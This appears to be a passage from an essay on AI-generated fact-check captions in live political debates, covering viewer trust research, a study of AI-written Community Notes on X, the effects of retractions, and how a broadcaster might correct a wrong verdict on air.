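Even a system that made no errors would annoy some viewers. The 2024 US debates show what happens when a broadcaster corrects a candidate in front of the audience, although they had no AI verdicts on screen.

On 10 September, ABC News moderators David Muir and Linsey Davis corrected Donald Trump several times in his debate with Kamala Harris. When Trump said that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, Muir replied that the city manager had told ABC there were no credible reports of this. Davis pointed out that no state allows anyone to kill a baby after birth. Trump complained that the debate had been three against one and said the next day that ABC should lose its licence.

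The moderators were right on both points, but critics objected because they had challenged Trump's facts repeatedly and Harris's hardly at all. Fact-checkers elsewhere also found far more false claims by Trump, so an equal number of corrections would not have shown fairness. But viewers who saw only the debate had no count of false claims to compare with the corrections.

Three weeks later, CBS News left fact-checking in the vice-presidential debate mainly to the candidates. When the moderator Margaret Brennan added that many Haitian migrants in Springfield had legal status, JD Vance objected that the rules barred fact-checks, and CBS soon cut the microphones. Brennan's statement was accurate too, but Vance's complaint was about procedure, and viewers could accept it without caring about immigration law. A broadcaster that plans to show AI verdicts should announce the rules beforehand and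 keep to them.

*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 people, that are better evidence about viewers' trust than a candidate's complaint. Political fact-checks reduced false beliefs in every format tested. But people who read one trusted news less, and thought the media more biased, than people who saw none. The effect was greatest when the fact-check contradicted something that suited the reader's own side.

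Some of the lost trust may come simply from contradicting someone. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* reports research in which people trusted journalists who corrected false claims less than those who confirmed true ones. All the participants had found the claims plausible beforehand, so the result may not apply to claims that people already find absurd. In Kiowa County Press' *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, the researchers suggest that debunking makes journalists seem negative. They propose giving more detail and avoiding attention-grabbing language, but hadn't tested either remedy.

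This gives a broadcaster another reason to show "supported" verdicts as well as refutations. A display that lights up only when somebody says something false will seem hostile, even if every verdict is right.

### AI-written notes that people rated highly

Viewers don't seem to reject a fact-check just because an AI wrote it. The best evidence comes from X, which lets AI systems propose Community Notes on posts that users have flagged. X labels these notes as AI-written, and users rate them like any others.

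For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built such a system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters scored each note 1 if it was helpful, 0.5 if somewhat helpful and 0 if not helpful.

X places each rater on a scale according to past ratings, with negative numbers for people who tend to rate like the political left and positive ones for the right. On average, the AI notes did better than human ones with left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker's main statistical model estimates the AI's advantage as

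advantage = 0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

where x is the rater's position on the scale. For a rater in the exact centre, that is about 10 percentage points. It shrinks towards both extremes and faster on the right, reaching zero at about −1.0 on the left and 0.55 on the right. Beyond those points, the model predicts that raters prefer the human notes. A simpler version with three groups gives an advantage of about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 1 point among right-leaning ones. "Better across the spectrum" is therefore true of the averages, but right-leaning raters were close to indifferent.

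X publicly displayed 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Much of this gap may be due to timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

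Raters more often marked the AI notes as neutral in tone and well sourced, which may explain the good ratings. This is useful for a broadcaster because it can control how neutral its wording is. But the raters judged whether notes were helpful, and a helpful-sounding note can be wrong. The AI also wrote a note only when it judged the evidence sufficient, and people screened the notes before publication. The study shows that people will accept AI fact-checks under those conditions, but not how they would react after one had wrongly accused a politician on live television.

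### What admitting an error costs

When a verdict turns out to be wrong, a broadcaster has to decide whether to say so. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested how retractions affect beliefs and trust in *The Corrections Dilemma*. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The real CBC had retracted a similar story. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from CBC, a message from somebody else questioning the story, both or neither.

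The table shows the effects compared with seeing neither. Both measures run from 1 to 4.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Criticism from a third party | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction worked very well as a correction. Without any correction, 63% of people thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53% after the criticism and 19% after the retraction. The retraction also reduced trust in CBC, but much less than it reduced belief in the claim.

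If trust were all that mattered, these results would favour keeping quiet. Silence doesn't lower trust if nobody notices the error and lowers it by 0.06 points if a critic does, whereas a retraction lowers it by at least 0.11. Admitting the error before the critic pointed it out had no clear benefit either, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People who saw both messages also lost more trust than those who saw only the retraction, which is some evidence that repeated reminders of a mistake reduce trust further.

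Silence is probably riskier in a debate than the experiment suggests. Its critic only asked questions about the story, and participants who saw only that message had no reason to think CBC was hiding anything. A candidate's campaign could play the original audio next to the wrong caption and ask why the broadcaster hadn't corrected it. The experiment also didn't test how a cover-up, or years of honest corrections, would affect trust.

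Some of the loss of trust is also deserved, because people who learned that CBC had published something unreliable had good reason to trust it slightly less. In an article for Nieman Lab, members of the research team argue that news organisations should correct errors even if they lose credibility in the short term. This is a view about journalists' duty rather than a finding, but it seems right, because a broadcaster that judged its fact-checking by viewers' trust alone would have an incentive to hide its mistakes.

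### What a correction on air needs

Suppose the system in the crime example transcribes "15%" as "50%", and the caption says "false". The presenter might later read out this correction:

"At 8:42 we labelled Maria Jones's claim about violent crime false, and we should not have. Our system transcribed 50%, but she said 15% in the cities. The figures for cities come out next month, so we can't yet say whether she is right. Our debate editor, Tom Hall, approved the caption and is responsible for it."

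It takes a little over 20 seconds. It withdraws the verdict without replacing it with "true", because the evidence doesn't support that either.

The correction should be as prominent as the mistake. If the caption appeared on the main broadcast, the correction belongs there too, during the same debate if possible, and on every social media account that posted the verdict. The US Society of Professional Journalists, for instance, already tells journalists to correct mistakes promptly and prominently. The experiment with CBC's story supports the rule indirectly, because a correction can only help people who see it. If a correction were as effective as that one and 80% of the audience saw it, the share believing the false claim would fall from 63% to about 28%. If only 10% found it on a website, the share would fall to about 59%.

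Repeating the correction at the end of the debate and in the next news bulletin should also help. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. The reminders may also lower trust in the broadcaster a little further, so it should repeat the corrected fact rather than dwell on its embarrassment.

If the broadcaster names the cause of an error, viewers can tell which other verdicts to doubt. They have reason to distrust captions about figures spoken over applause if the system misheard a number, and captions about recent statistics if it used an outdated source. Jones and colleagues found that people need feedback to judge an AI well, but they didn't test whether explaining the cause adds anything. For now, the case for explaining it rests on the professional norm that journalists should explain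 their corrections. The broadcaster should also avoid making the explanation sound like an excuse. Saying "our system transcribed 50%" rather than "the AI got it wrong" tells viewers what happened and acknowledges that the system is the broadcaster's.

A public log should list every verdict, with the time, the candidate, the sources and any later change. It lets people who have seen only the clip find out that the other 45 verdicts were right, and it lets both campaigns count the errors that affected each side. The broadcaster should publish how many verdicts it changed after review, as Verum Signal does, along with the results of checks on a random sample of verdicts that nobody complained about. Without those checks, the candidate whose supporters complain more will appear to have suffered more errors. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires its members to correct mistakes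 openly, but there is little direct evidence on whether logs change viewers' trust. Most viewers will never open a log, but journalists and campaigns will, and their accounts of it will reach more people than the log itself.

The case for naming a responsible person rests on surveys and on the newsroom practice of putting an editor's name to what is published. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a survey of 2,000 UK adults, advises media companies to keep human oversight visible through bylines, editorial sign-off and clear responsibility. In that survey, 43% said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if somebody fact-checked the output. These are stated preferences, and the survey doesn't show that a name on the screen would change how people react to an error.

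The named person should have real control over the display, not just be a spokesperson. During the debate, they should be able to correct a caption, hold all further verdicts on a subject or switch the display off without asking the vendor. The BBC had to wait more than a month for Apple to take such a step, and a debate lasts only about 90 minutes.
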